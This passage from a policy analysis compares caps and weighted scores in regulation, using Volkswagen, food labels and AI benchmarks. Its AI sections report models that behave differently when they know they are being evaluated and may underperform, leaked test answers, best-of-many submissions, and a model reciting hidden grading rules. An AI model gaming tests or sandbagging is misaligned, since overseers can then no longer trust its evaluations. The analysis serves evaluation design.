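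The cases support one earlier prediction, that a false measurement does more damage when a regulator adds results together. Volkswagen's false NOx results allowed its cars to emit more NOx, but not more carbon monoxide, which has its own cap. By contrast, the understated emissions figures for plug-in hybrids lower a manufacturer's average, which allows it to sell more petrol cars with high emissions. If every car had to stay below 100 grams, the hybrids would still pass because of their false figures, but a petrol car rated at 140 would fail. Such a cap would also ban most petrol cars immediately, which helps explain why legislators chose an average. These results are averaged across cars, so they offer only an analogy for adding together different kinds of harm.

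A cap also made Volkswagen's excess emissions easy to interpret, because Thompson and colleagues could compare NOx readings with one published limit. Under a weighted score, a high NOx reading alone would not have shown that a car was over the limit, since low readings for other pollutants might have offset it. The researchers would still have noticed that the road and laboratory figures disagreed, but Volkswagen would have had one more possible excuse.

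Separate limits do not stop manufacturers from improving on one measure at the expense of another if one of the tests is weak. Diesel engines burn less fuel than petrol engines, which helps a manufacturer meet a carbon dioxide target, but their NOx emissions are harder to control. For years, Europe combined a steadily tightening carbon dioxide target with a NOx test that cars could pass while emitting several times the limit on the road. Manufacturers could therefore lower carbon dioxide at the expense of NOx without failing either requirement, a trade that a weighted score would have openly allowed. Fuel taxes also favoured diesel in many countries, so it is hard to say how much of its popularity came from the combination of the two limits.

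People study Volkswagen and New Zealand's houses because they went badly wrong, and rarely study standards that worked, such as those for bicycle brakes. A regulator can learn from these cases how performance standards fail, but cannot use them to estimate how often they fail.

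## What happened when food was labelled by thresholds and by scores

Food labels allow a closer comparison, because governments have applied both designs to much the same products. Chile sets a separate limit for each of four nutrients and requires a warning on the packet for every limit a product exceeds. Australia and New Zealand's Health Star Rating subtracts points for a food's good components from points for its bad ones and converts the result into stars. In both systems, manufacturers can change a recipe to get a better label.

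### Chile's warnings

Chile has required the warnings since June 2016. Sugar, calories, sodium and saturated fat each have their own limit, so a product can carry up to four warnings, and low sodium does not remove a warning about sugar. This works like a capped standard, except that shops may still sell a product that exceeds a limit. Schools may not sell products with warnings, and firms may not advertise them to children under 14. Foods with no added sugar, sodium, saturated fat, honey or syrup are exempt, so plain oats carry no warning even though they exceed the calorie limit.

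Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied 94 breakfast cereals under the first set of limits. They compared the nutrition tables on the packets before the law with those in 2018:

| Per 100 g of cereal | Sugar | Calories |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 22.5 g | 350 kcal |
| Cereals above the limit in 2016 | 27 | 55 |
| Of these, below the limit in 2018 | 9 | 13 |
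| Of these, only just below it | 6 | 8 |
| Average before the law | 21.54 g | 383.6 kcal |
| Average in 2018 | 19.06 g | 372.8 kcal |
| Change in the average | −11.5% | −2.8% |

The averages give more weight to cereals that sold well before the law. Most manufacturers that got below a limit stopped just under it, as car makers do at the steps in a fuel tax. But their cereals did contain less sugar or fewer calories, so this clustering was at least partly a real improvement. Two thirds of the cereals that started above the sugar limit stayed above it.

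Manufacturers had good reason to avoid a warning, because sales of cereals with warnings fell by about 26 percent relative to cereals without them. Among cereals that people had wrongly believed to be low in calories, sales fell by about 40 percent, and the drop lasted. Cereals that people already knew to be fattening lost some sales at first, but the effect faded after about six months.

### Why the best limit may be stricter than it looks

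If recipes never changed, a limit could help only by informing shoppers. The best limit would be the one that most usefully separated better cereals from worse ones. Shoppers would learn very little from a limit that nearly every cereal exceeded.

But when manufacturers respond, the limit also determines how much sugar they remove. Suppose a cereal contains 25 grams of sugar per 100 grams, and its maker would remove up to 8 grams to avoid a warning. With a limit of 22.5, the maker removes 2.5 grams, and with a limit of 18, it removes 7. With a limit of 15, it would have to remove 10 grams, so it keeps the old recipe and accepts the warning.

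Barahona and colleagues therefore argue for a stricter limit than the most informative one. In their model of the cereal market, moving to the stricter limit cuts sugar intake by a further 38 percent and raises the benefit to consumers by 20 percent. The model assumes that manufacturers can replace sugar without changing the taste, which is easier for some foods than for others. By the same reasoning, a regulator that bases a cap on AI systems only on how existing systems perform may set it too loosely, because it overlooks what developers could achieve under a stricter cap.

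### The same limits across all foods

In *Food Labeling Policies* (2025), Barahona, Otero and colleagues extended the research to the rest of the supermarket, using purchases at Walmart, which accounts for over 40 percent of Chile's supermarket sales. The sugar customers bought per dollar spent on food fell by 9 percent, from 27.3 to 24.9 grams, and the calories fell by 6 percent, from 488 to 457, partly because shoppers chose different products and partly because recipes changed. These figures compare purchases before and after the law, so other changes in Chile may have contributed.

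Manufacturers' responses varied greatly between foods. They reformulated nearly all the yogurts that had exceeded the limits, but only 5 percent of the cookies. Yogurt makers can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener, but cookies need sugar for bulk and may crumble without it. When Chile tightened its limits in 2018 and 2019, manufacturers reformulated foods to fall just below each new limit, but only where doing so was cheap.

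A cookie maker that can remove a quarter of the sugar, but not the half needed to avoid a warning, may gain nothing from the smaller cut. Uniform limits also left many shoppers without help. Categories that made up 59 percent of spending had warnings on virtually every product or virtually none, and Barahona and colleagues found that the warnings hardly moved shoppers from one category to another. They conclude that regulators should set limits with particular categories in mind. For AI, this would support different caps for different uses.

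The yogurts also show how a cap can push firms towards something that nobody measures. Chile does not limit sweeteners, so a manufacturer that replaces sugar with them loses the warning even if the sweetener has risks of its own. The substitution is gaming only to the extent that the sweetener cancels out the benefit of less sugar, and nutrition tables cannot show how far it does.

### How protein and fibre earn stars

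The Health Star Rating runs from half a star to five. Manufacturers have been able to use it voluntarily since 2014. A food gets baseline points for energy, saturated fat, sugar and sodium, and loses points for protein, fibre and its content of fruit, vegetables, nuts and legumes. A low final score earns more stars:

> final score = baseline points − fruit and vegetable points − protein points − fibre points

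The tables that follow apply this formula to a sugary breakfast cereal with almost no fruit or nuts. The points come from *Call for submissions* (2026), a consultation paper by Food Standards Australia New Zealand (FSANZ), the food regulator for both countries. The quantities are averages for real cereals, taken from FSANZ's *Performance of the Health Star Rating algorithm* (2026).

| Per 100 g | Amount | Points |
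|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1,609 kJ | 4 |
| Saturated fat | 1.0 g | 0 |
| Sugar | 24.0 g | 5 |
| Sodium | 191 mg | 2 |
| Baseline total | | 11 |

The number of stars then depends on how much protein and fibre the cereal contains:

| Protein | Fibre | Points subtracted | Final score | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Almost none | 0 | 11 | 2.5 |
| 6.5 g | 3.2 g | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 12.4 g | 9.1 g | 7 + 9 = 16 | −5 | 4 |

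A manufacturer that starts with the three-star recipe can reach four stars by adding protein and fibre without removing any of the 24 grams of sugar. Removing all the sugar and changing nothing else would save only five points and give the cereal 3.5 stars. The four-star cereal would have exceeded Chile's first limits for both sugar and calories (1,609 kilojoules is about 385 kilocalories) and, unless exempt, would have carried two warnings.

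The star system restricts this kind of compensation. A food with 13 or more baseline points gets no credit for protein unless it also earns at least five points for fruit, vegetables, nuts and legumes. If the sugar in the four-star cereal rose to 28.5 grams, it would have 12 baseline points and keep its four stars. At 28.6 grams it would have 13, lose its seven protein points and fall to three stars. The rule limits how far protein can offset high sugar, but it also creates a threshold at which an extra tenth of a gram of sugar can lower the rating by a whole star.

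### Do the stars match dietary advice?

FSANZ calculated ratings for 21,675 packaged foods, whether or not the packets displayed them, and compared the results with Australia's dietary guidelines. The guidelines recommend "core" foods, such as vegetables, grains and milk, and advise people to limit "discretionary" foods, such as confectionery and crisps. FSANZ counted a rating as matching the guidelines if a core food had at least three stars or a discretionary food had fewer than three.

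By this measure, 79 percent of the ratings matched. But 27 percent of discretionary foods got three stars or more, including over half of the discretionary snack bars. Seventeen sugar-based sweets got the full five stars. And 15 percent of core foods, including 55 percent of core cheeses, got fewer than three stars.

To find out how much the good components contributed to this, FSANZ removed the points for each one in turn:

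| Points removed | All foods that match | Core foods that match | Discretionary foods that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 85% | 73% |
| Fibre | 80% | 82% | 79% |
| Fruit, vegetables, nuts and legumes | 77% | 80% | 75% |
| Protein | 75% | 73% | 77% |

FSANZ concludes from the small shifts in the overall figures that no single element drives the system's performance, but these shifts are the net result of larger changes that partly cancel out. Without fibre points, 590 discretionary foods fall below three stars, which brings them into line with the guidelines, but so do 350 core foods, which should stay above it. Although 940 foods cross the three-star line, the net gain is 240 foods, or about one percentage point.

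The choice of points greatly affects the results for some products. Removing the fibre points raises the number of snack bars that match the guidelines from 315 to 498 out of 661. Removing the fruit and vegetable points instead lowers the number of matching juices from 210 to 17 out of 383. A regulator that tests a weighted score by changing its weights should therefore check the results for each type of product, because the average can stay stable even when one group's ratings depend almost entirely on a disputed weight.

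### Are manufacturers gaming the stars?

Snack bars seem prone to substitution, because a manufacturer can add fibre instead of removing sugar. FSANZ found that 7,429 foods would lose at least half a star without their fibre points. Of these, 2,660 contained refined fibre such as inulin or cellulose, including 404 snack bars. The dietitian Eden Barrett argues in The George Institute's *Adding ultra-processing to Health Star Rating offsets ‘health halo’ effect* that manufacturers can "game" the stars by adding isolated fibre, protein and artificial sweeteners.

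An ingredient list does not reveal why a manufacturer chose an ingredient, though. Gums and pectin count as fibre, but they also thicken food. Better evidence comes from Bablani, Ni Mhurchu and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of voluntary front-of-pack nutrition labelling on packaged food reformulation*. They followed packaged foods in Auckland and Sydney supermarkets between 2013 and 2019 and compared changes in products that adopted the stars with changes in products that never did:

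| Change relative to products without stars | New Zealand | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium | −4.0% | −1.4% |
| Sugar | −2.3% | −1.1%, possibly due to chance |
| Fibre | +1.9% | −1.6% |
| Protein | No clear change | No clear change |

The clearest change was a reduction in sodium, which counts against a food's rating. If manufacturers had raised their star ratings mainly through cheap additions, protein and fibre should have risen in both countries instead. This is evidence against widespread substitution, at least in existing products. The study could not estimate the effect on new products, and a firm may find it easier to launch a protein bar than to change an existing food. The fibre results are also less reliable than the rest because only about 40 percent of the records included a fibre figure.

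The improvements were small, averaging 0.07 stars in New Zealand and 0.03 in Australia. Products that began with 1.5 stars or fewer gained more, about 0.1 stars in each country. That fits the argument that a graded score rewards improvements to products far from any pass mark. But the lowest-rated products also have the most room to improve, so the design of the score may not explain their larger gains.

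### A ceiling for ultra-processed foods

Some nutritionists want the stars to take account of industrial processing, which they think harms health in ways that nutrient figures miss. Barrett, Pettigrew and colleagues (2024), in *Modifying the Health Star Rating nutrient profiling algorithm to account for ultra‐processing*, tested several changes on 25,486 products. One change limited every ultra-processed food to three stars, however good its other results. This combines a score with a cap, much as Euro NCAP does when it refuses five stars to a car with a red grade for any part of the body.

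The ceiling increased agreement with NOVA, a system that classifies foods by how much processing they have undergone, from 66 to 88 percent of products. That gain was almost guaranteed, because the researchers used an adapted version of the NOVA classes to decide which foods to hold down. Agreement with the dietary guidelines, for which they required core foods to have at least 3.5 stars, fell from 77 to 69 percent. The effect varied by type of food:

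| Agreement with the dietary guidelines | Original stars | With the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience foods | 75% | 23% |
| Cereal and grain products | 79% | 46% |
| Bread and bakery products | 84% | 70% |
| Snack foods | 76% | 92% |
| All foods | 77% | 69% |

The ceiling brought snack ratings closer to the guidelines, but it lowered the ratings of many foods that the guidelines recommend. The George Institute acknowledges that wholegrain breads lose stars under its proposals, although research does not seem to link them to poorer health. A milder version applied the ceiling only to foods that already had at least ten baseline points. It left agreement with the guidelines almost unchanged, at 76 percent, but raised agreement with NOVA only to 70 percent.

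Adding a cap to a score therefore does not settle which risks should be capped. The existing guidelines, from 2013, do not cover ultra-processing, which is the reason FSANZ gave for leaving it out of the stars. The guidelines are also not a fully independent test of the stars. Barrett and colleagues note that the guidelines class a breakfast cereal without added fruit as discretionary if it is at least 30 percent sugar. The stars and the guidelines agree partly because both penalise sugar. Neither comparison measures whether people who follow the stars become healthier.

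### Choosing which products to label

Australia's star ratings are voluntary, so a firm can leave a bad rating off the packet. Bablani and colleagues found that more than 35 percent of products that earned four stars or more displayed them, compared with less than 15 percent of those that earned two or fewer. Chile's warnings are mandatory, so a packet without one is either within the limits or exempt. Shoppers in Australia can infer much less from missing stars.

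Because display is selective, the scheme looks better or worse depending on whether researchers count all foods or only those displaying stars. *Evaluating Nutrient-Based Indices against Food- and Diet-Based Indices* (2020) concluded that the stars gave a "health halo" to half of the discretionary foods displaying them. FSANZ's later figure of 27 percent covers all discretionary foods, most of which probably displayed no stars. The two studies also used different versions of the formula, so the lower figure is not evidence that the ratings became more accurate.

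The voluntary rules permit a form of mixing. The maker of a variety pack may display one rating based on the average nutrient content of everything inside, so a sugary cereal packed with plainer ones can carry a higher rating than it would alone. FSANZ has proposed that such packs show either the lowest rating or a separate rating for each food. Applying caps to each model in an AI service is the same remedy, but it is much harder to enforce because the models are not packaged separately.

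By late 2025, only 39 percent of the intended products in Australia and 36 percent in New Zealand displayed stars, far below the 70 percent target. In February 2026, ministers asked FSANZ to prepare a proposal for a compulsory scheme. In May, FSANZ concluded that a compulsory scheme appeared to be warranted and invited comments.

### Comparing the two systems

Sugar fell by 11.5 percent in Chilean cereals but by only 1 or 2 percent in foods that adopted stars. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that separate limits work much better than a score. The Chilean figure covers one type of food, gives more weight to popular products and has no comparison group. The figure for the stars covers many types of food, treats every product equally and subtracts changes that also occurred in foods without stars. Such changes can be substantial, since 11.4 percent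 of Australian products that never displayed stars still improved by at least half a star.

The study of the star labels also covers only firms that volunteered. A compulsory scheme could have a smaller effect than the study found, because some firms may have adopted the label to advertise a healthier recipe they were already planning. It could also have a larger effect, because the firms that stayed out sold many of the least healthy foods, which seem to change most when they are labelled.

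The labels also differ in a way that has little to do with caps or scores. Chile puts a plain warning on a product that is high in sugar, while even the worst food in Australia gets half a star. In experiments in real shops, the stars had little effect on what most people bought. If Chile had combined its four measurements into one score and printed "unhealthy" on every product above a limit, manufacturers might have responded just as strongly.

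Both systems also put much less pressure on firms than a licensing rule would. A cereal with a warning loses some sales, whereas an AI system that failed a compulsory cap would be shut out of the market. Its developer would therefore have a stronger reason both to improve the system and to cheat. The food studies cannot show how much cheating to expect, because they rely on manufacturers' own nutrition figures, and a falsely low sugar figure would have looked like a better recipe.

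A fair test would make both designs compulsory, attach the same consequences to failing either, and set them to be equally strict overall. Researchers could assign the designs at random to many narrow categories of food, so that differences such as the one between yogurts and cookies would average out. Assigning them by region would work poorly because manufacturers tend to sell one recipe nationwide. Researchers would also need to analyse the food in a laboratory, include new products, and measure ingredients that neither rule covers, such as sweeteners. If Australia and New Zealand make the stars compulsory, researchers will at least be able to see how manufacturers behave when they can no longer leave a bad score off the packet.

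## Whether AI tests can support either design

Tests of AI systems are much less dependable than measurements of the sugar in a cereal, which barely differ from one laboratory to another. Most AI tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a developer can get a good mark for reasons unrelated to safety. Caps and weighted scores both depend on accurate marks. If the marks are wrong, a dangerous system can pass under either design, but some errors affect one design more than the other.

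### Leaked test questions

If test questions end up in a model's training data, the model can recite the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on four base models and 20 benchmarks. Base models are trained to predict text, and other developers build on them. For each benchmark, the experimenters showed each model some solved examples and one new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with the correct answers, though none of these had appeared in the prompt. One model reproduced a spelling mistake from the original.

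The experimenters counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the answer. They then recalculated each model's average with every leaked question marked wrong:

| Base model | Usual average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong | Leaked questions in one coding benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 96% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 74% |
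| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 9% |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. But it also misses any questions that a model had memorised and didn't recite.

Leaks do more damage to a weighted score than to separate limits. Three benchmarks, on coding, elementary science and school mathematics, account for about three quarters of ERNIE's drop. If a regulator had set a minimum for each of the 20 benchmarks, those leaks would have helped the model meet three of the minimums. In an average, they added almost 13 points, which could offset poor results on any other benchmark.

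These benchmarks measure ability. In safety testing, a developer's incentives depend on what the test rewards. Leaked questions help the developer if the test rewards a model for refusing to explain poisons. If the test measures how well a model can attack a computer network, leaked answers make the model look more dangerous, so the worry is instead that it will underperform. Models can recognise some tests or underperform on them, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo's work with OpenAI has shown that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated.

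### The best of 27 variants

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of chatbots. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and a formula turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the organisers let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models.

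To see how much this helps, the researchers secretly entered the same model twice. One copy got a rating of 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Since the copies were identical, the gap was due to chance, but a company that could hide the lower rating would have gained several places. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the site. Their conclusion hardly depends on trusting them, though, because random error gives an advantage to any company that can make more attempts and keep the best result.

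The same method would work on a regulator that let developers test in private and submit their best result. Suppose a system exceeds its cap on each of three risks by one standard error, which is the typical size of a chance deviation. The alternative is a score that limits the sum of the three results to the sum of the caps. If each variant is equally unsafe and the errors are independent, the chances of passing are:

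| | One attempt | Best of 27 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate caps | 0.4% | 10% |
| Score | 4% | 68% |

To meet the caps, a single variant has to be lucky on all three tests. Under the score, a very lucky result on one test can make up for ordinary results on the others. Caps lose this protection against luck when a system exceeds only one of them, because its chance of passing then rises from 16 percent with one attempt to 99 percent with 27. But if its other results were good, the system might have passed under a score at the first attempt.

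Private testing also gives companies more of the users' requests to train on. Singh, Nan and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's later training from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a benchmark that closely resembles the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. They recommend publishing every result and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

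### The version that people use

Singh, Nan and colleagues write that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to the public. The two can differ even if developers don't cheat, because they may change a chatbot's hidden instructions, remove a filter that blocks too many harmless requests or update the model a month after the test. The regulator then has the same problem as with Volkswagen's cars, which met the emissions limit only in the laboratory.

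Testing the released version isn't always enough either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the released version could not have caught some recent incidents, which began much earlier in development. A company's staff may use a model long before the public can, and the danger may depend as much on how the company monitors the model as on the model itself.

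None of this favours either caps or scores when a regulator decides whether to approve a system, because the regulator would be judging the wrong version under both designs. The choice between them matters more when an inspector later checks the system in use.

### Counting one thing several times

A weighted score works best if each test measures something the others don't. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with rankings on tests of general ability than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse.

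In one question from a popular bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on this test resemble rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias test that AI companies report. A regulator that added up scores from several tests like this might mostly reward developers for making their models more capable.

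Safety tests also overlap. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), eight safety benchmarks measured only three separate abilities across 134 models. Three measured how strictly a model refuses requests, and a fourth measured the same tendency but scored stricter models lower. If a regulator gave all eight the same weight, three eighths of the score would reward strictness and one eighth would penalise it.

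Duplicate caps do less harm, because when two tests measure the same thing, only the stricter cap has any effect. Capping two tests can even be useful when improving on one tends to worsen the other, as in the Chinese standard, which limits both harmful answers and needless refusals.

But Desai and colleagues also report that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank different models best, which is a bigger problem for caps than for scorecards. A system might pass or fail a cap on bias depending on which bias test the regulator picked, and a developer allowed to choose the test would pick the one on which its system scored best. A regulator could reduce the dependence on any one test by averaging several tests for each risk and capping the average, provided that the tests all measure the same risk.

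The same model can score very differently on different safety tests. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared 18 models on three safety tests for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, had the best safety score, 0.89 out of 1, on a test of whether models carry out harmful tasks. It had nearly the worst score, 0.32, on resisting malicious instructions hidden in its data. On the first test, a model gets the same credit for failing at a harmful task as for refusing it, so less capable models can look safe.

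Such comparisons need many models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two kinds of safety across seven models, which looked like a strong trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A regulator that set its weights using the first figure would have corrected for a trade-off that may not exist.

### Results close to a limit

Random error can easily decide a close result. The two identical models on Chatbot Arena scored 17 points apart, so with a pass mark of 1,060, one would have passed and the other failed. Random error causes more wrongful rejections under separate caps than under a weighted score.

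The rules for marking unusable answers can change a test result more than chance does. In Wang and colleagues' test of hidden instructions, the share of usable answers ranged from 39 to 100 percent across models. Suppose attacks succeed in 10 percent of the usable answers from the model with the 39 percent share. If testers treat every unusable answer as safe, the overall rate is about 4 percent. If they treat every one as a successful attack, it is 65 percent. A confidence margin doesn't cover this uncertainty, because it allows only for chance. Under either design, the regulator has to settle such rules before the test, when developers don't yet know which rule would help them.

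### Risks with no agreed test

Some disagreements are about values as well as measurement. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than the much weaker GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design a weapon. A better test cannot determine how much that ability should count against a model.

Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that since August 2026 the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own tests and ask for corrections. But developers still mostly decide when a test is conclusive. For instance, when OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, the model sometimes refused. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This was the cautious choice, because counting them as failures would have made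 the model look less dangerous.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of where developers make such judgements and require developers to state what they chose and why. This would help with either design, since a cap or weight means little if developers can decide how to count refusals.

A regulator can't set a sensible cap on a risk such as biological weapons, because estimates of the expected harm are too weak to justify a number. It could include a rough measure in a score and give it a small weight, but then even an alarming result would barely change the total. If the regulator leaves the risk out, readers can see the gap in a list of caps but may assume that a total score covers every risk.

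### A simulated market for AI tests

Researchers can't observe how developers would respond to different tests in otherwise identical worlds, so Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, built a simulation. Six AI companies compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds, each representing a month. An evaluator publishes test results, the media report on results and accidents, four types of funder decide whom to finance, and a regulator can intervene. In some runs, language models make the decisions for the companies, funders and regulator, while in others the actors follow simple fixed rules.

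Each company's system has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Each benchmark is a weighted sum of these abilities, using weights hidden from the actors. Companies guess the weights from past results and divide their budgets among research, safety and product development. Customers' satisfaction depends on the true abilities, so the simulation can compare a system's published score with its value to customers.

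The researchers compared making all benchmarks public with making them all private. When language models made the decisions, secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but widened it on the three that covered following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The public clinical benchmark mainly rewarded knowledge, while the private version gave more credit to reasoning, at which the companies were already strong because other benchmarks rewarded it. Scores therefore rose without the systems becoming more useful to customers.

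This result depends heavily on how the researchers modeled secrecy. They gave private benchmarks slightly different weights from public ones to represent several effects, including leaks and training for the test. When they kept the weights the same, the pattern disappeared. In the runs with fixed rules, over 90 percent of the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights. On 11 of the 13 benchmarks, secrecy had no detectable effect on the abilities.

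The simulation can't show whether secret tests would make real developers behave better. Dave and colleagues describe it as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. They chose the benchmark weights and estimated the customers' needs partly by judgement. When they count only the customers who care most about safety, 4 of the 13 results change direction. They also modelled a market in which leaderboards steer customers, and say it is unclear whether the results apply where a regulator must approve each product.

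It does point to the practical danger that a secret test may reward something slightly different from what the law requires. Caps don't avoid this danger, because a benchmark that mixes several abilities is already a small weighted score, as is the pooled pass rate in China's standard.

### An eye test and a chatbot

Some AI systems do have tests that can support separate limits. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eyes of people with diabetes for damage that can lead to blindness. Its trial had two main accuracy targets, fixed in advance. One was for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software flags. The other was for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic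 retinopathy in primary care offices*, enrolled 900 people and compared the software's answers with those of expert graders:

| | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | Above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The device exceeded both targets, but it would have failed a stricter rule requiring the lower end of each interval to be above its target.

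A minimum for the average of sensitivity and specificity would have protected patients less than separate targets. A device that exactly meets both targets averages 83.75 percent. A device with 70 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity averages 84.5 percent, so it would pass, even though it misses 30 percent of the people with the disease instead of 15 percent.

A combined figure can even reward a system that gives the same answer every time. In one of the tests that Wang and colleagues studied, a model reads records of what an AI agent did and classifies each record as safe or unsafe. The headline result is the F1 score, the combined measure that developers also use for melanoma detectors. A program that labeled every record "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than 5 of the 21 real models. It would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, so any reasonable minimum for specificity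 would exclude it.

The eye test works because the software answers one question about one group of patients, and experts can establish the right answer. People ask a general chatbot about almost anything, so there is no standard population of requests from which to draw a fair sample, and experts may disagree about what the chatbot should say. The patients in the eye trial also had no reason to deceive the software, whereas a criminal will look for wording that gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot.

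The closest equivalent for a chatbot is probably a pair of rates, one for refusing dangerous requests and one for answering harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more of the dangerous requests tend to answer fewer of the harmless ones, which is a good reason to set a limit on each rate. But both rates depend on which requests the tester chooses. Adding more obviously dangerous and obviously harmless requests improves both rates without any change to the chatbot. A regulator could get closer to the medical example by approving a general model for one use at a time, such as summarising letters between doctors, and testing it on a sample of real letters.

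### Secret and changing tests

Hiding a test from a model while it works may not be enough to prevent leaks. Terminal-Bench gives AI agents computing tasks and grades their work with tests they can't see. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify how high or low the voices may go. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list its instructions, it included the exact vocal ranges from the hidden test.

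While solving 63 tasks, the model stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of them, compared with 1 for its predecessor. A program counted these cases, so some may be mistaken. But it is hard to see how a model could guess all four ranges, and the most likely source is its training data. A regulator would therefore have to keep its tests from developers, as well as hide them from the model during the examination.

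Regularly changing the questions helps reveal memorisation. The same experimenters tested two models on 89 coding tasks and then on slightly altered versions. One model's success rate fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent and the other's from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. The altered tasks may have been harder, which could explain some of the drop, but a regulator could check this by giving both versions to people who had seen neither.

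*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that keeping a test set private closes only one route to inflated scores. For example, an agent with internet access may still find the answers during the test. Results also depend on the software around the model and on how hard testers try to bring out its abilities.

Keeping test questions secret matters more under a weighted score, because leaks do more damage there. Replacing the questions causes more problems under caps. If the new set is slightly harder, an unchanged system's rate of dangerous answers might rise from 1.9 to 2.1 percent and break a 2 percent cap. In a weighted score, small changes in the difficulty of different tests partly cancel out.

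### Checks after release and incident reports

Inspectors can catch a difference between the tested and released versions by using the system as ordinary customers do, without telling the developer. Such checks suit caps better than weighted scores because one result clearly above a cap proves a breach, as with Volkswagen's emissions. To check a weighted score, an inspector usually has to measure every risk, including those that need experts to mark the answers.

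Random checks can also work when a regulator lacks the resources to repeat every test. Suppose a system breaks one of ten caps, and an inspector tests one randomly chosen cap each month. If the test reliably detects the breach, the inspector has a 72 percent chance of finding it within a year.

Incident reports record harm itself instead of test results. A regulator could use them to check whether systems that leak less data in tests also leak less in use. It would also need to know how much people use each system, since a popular chatbot will have more incidents than an obscure one. The reports would come too late for rare disasters.

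Incident data is more useful to a regulator that uses a weighted scorecard than to one that uses caps, because the scorecard requires it to decide how much each type of harm counts relative to the others. Reports of how badly leaks and wrong answers harm their victims would help it set those weights. A regulator that uses caps mainly needs to know whether each cap is set at the right level.

### Evaluators inside the companies

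Outsiders usually can't see whether a developer trained on test questions or tried 27 variants before submitting one, but someone with access to the developer's records might. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR has six people there and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

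The effect of that power became clear within three weeks. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions and say where it had removed something. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

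A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The commercial reason may be genuine, but parliament still has to rely on METR's word for a conclusion that Anthropic says it broadly agrees with.

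OpenAI announced a similar programme in November with four outside organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

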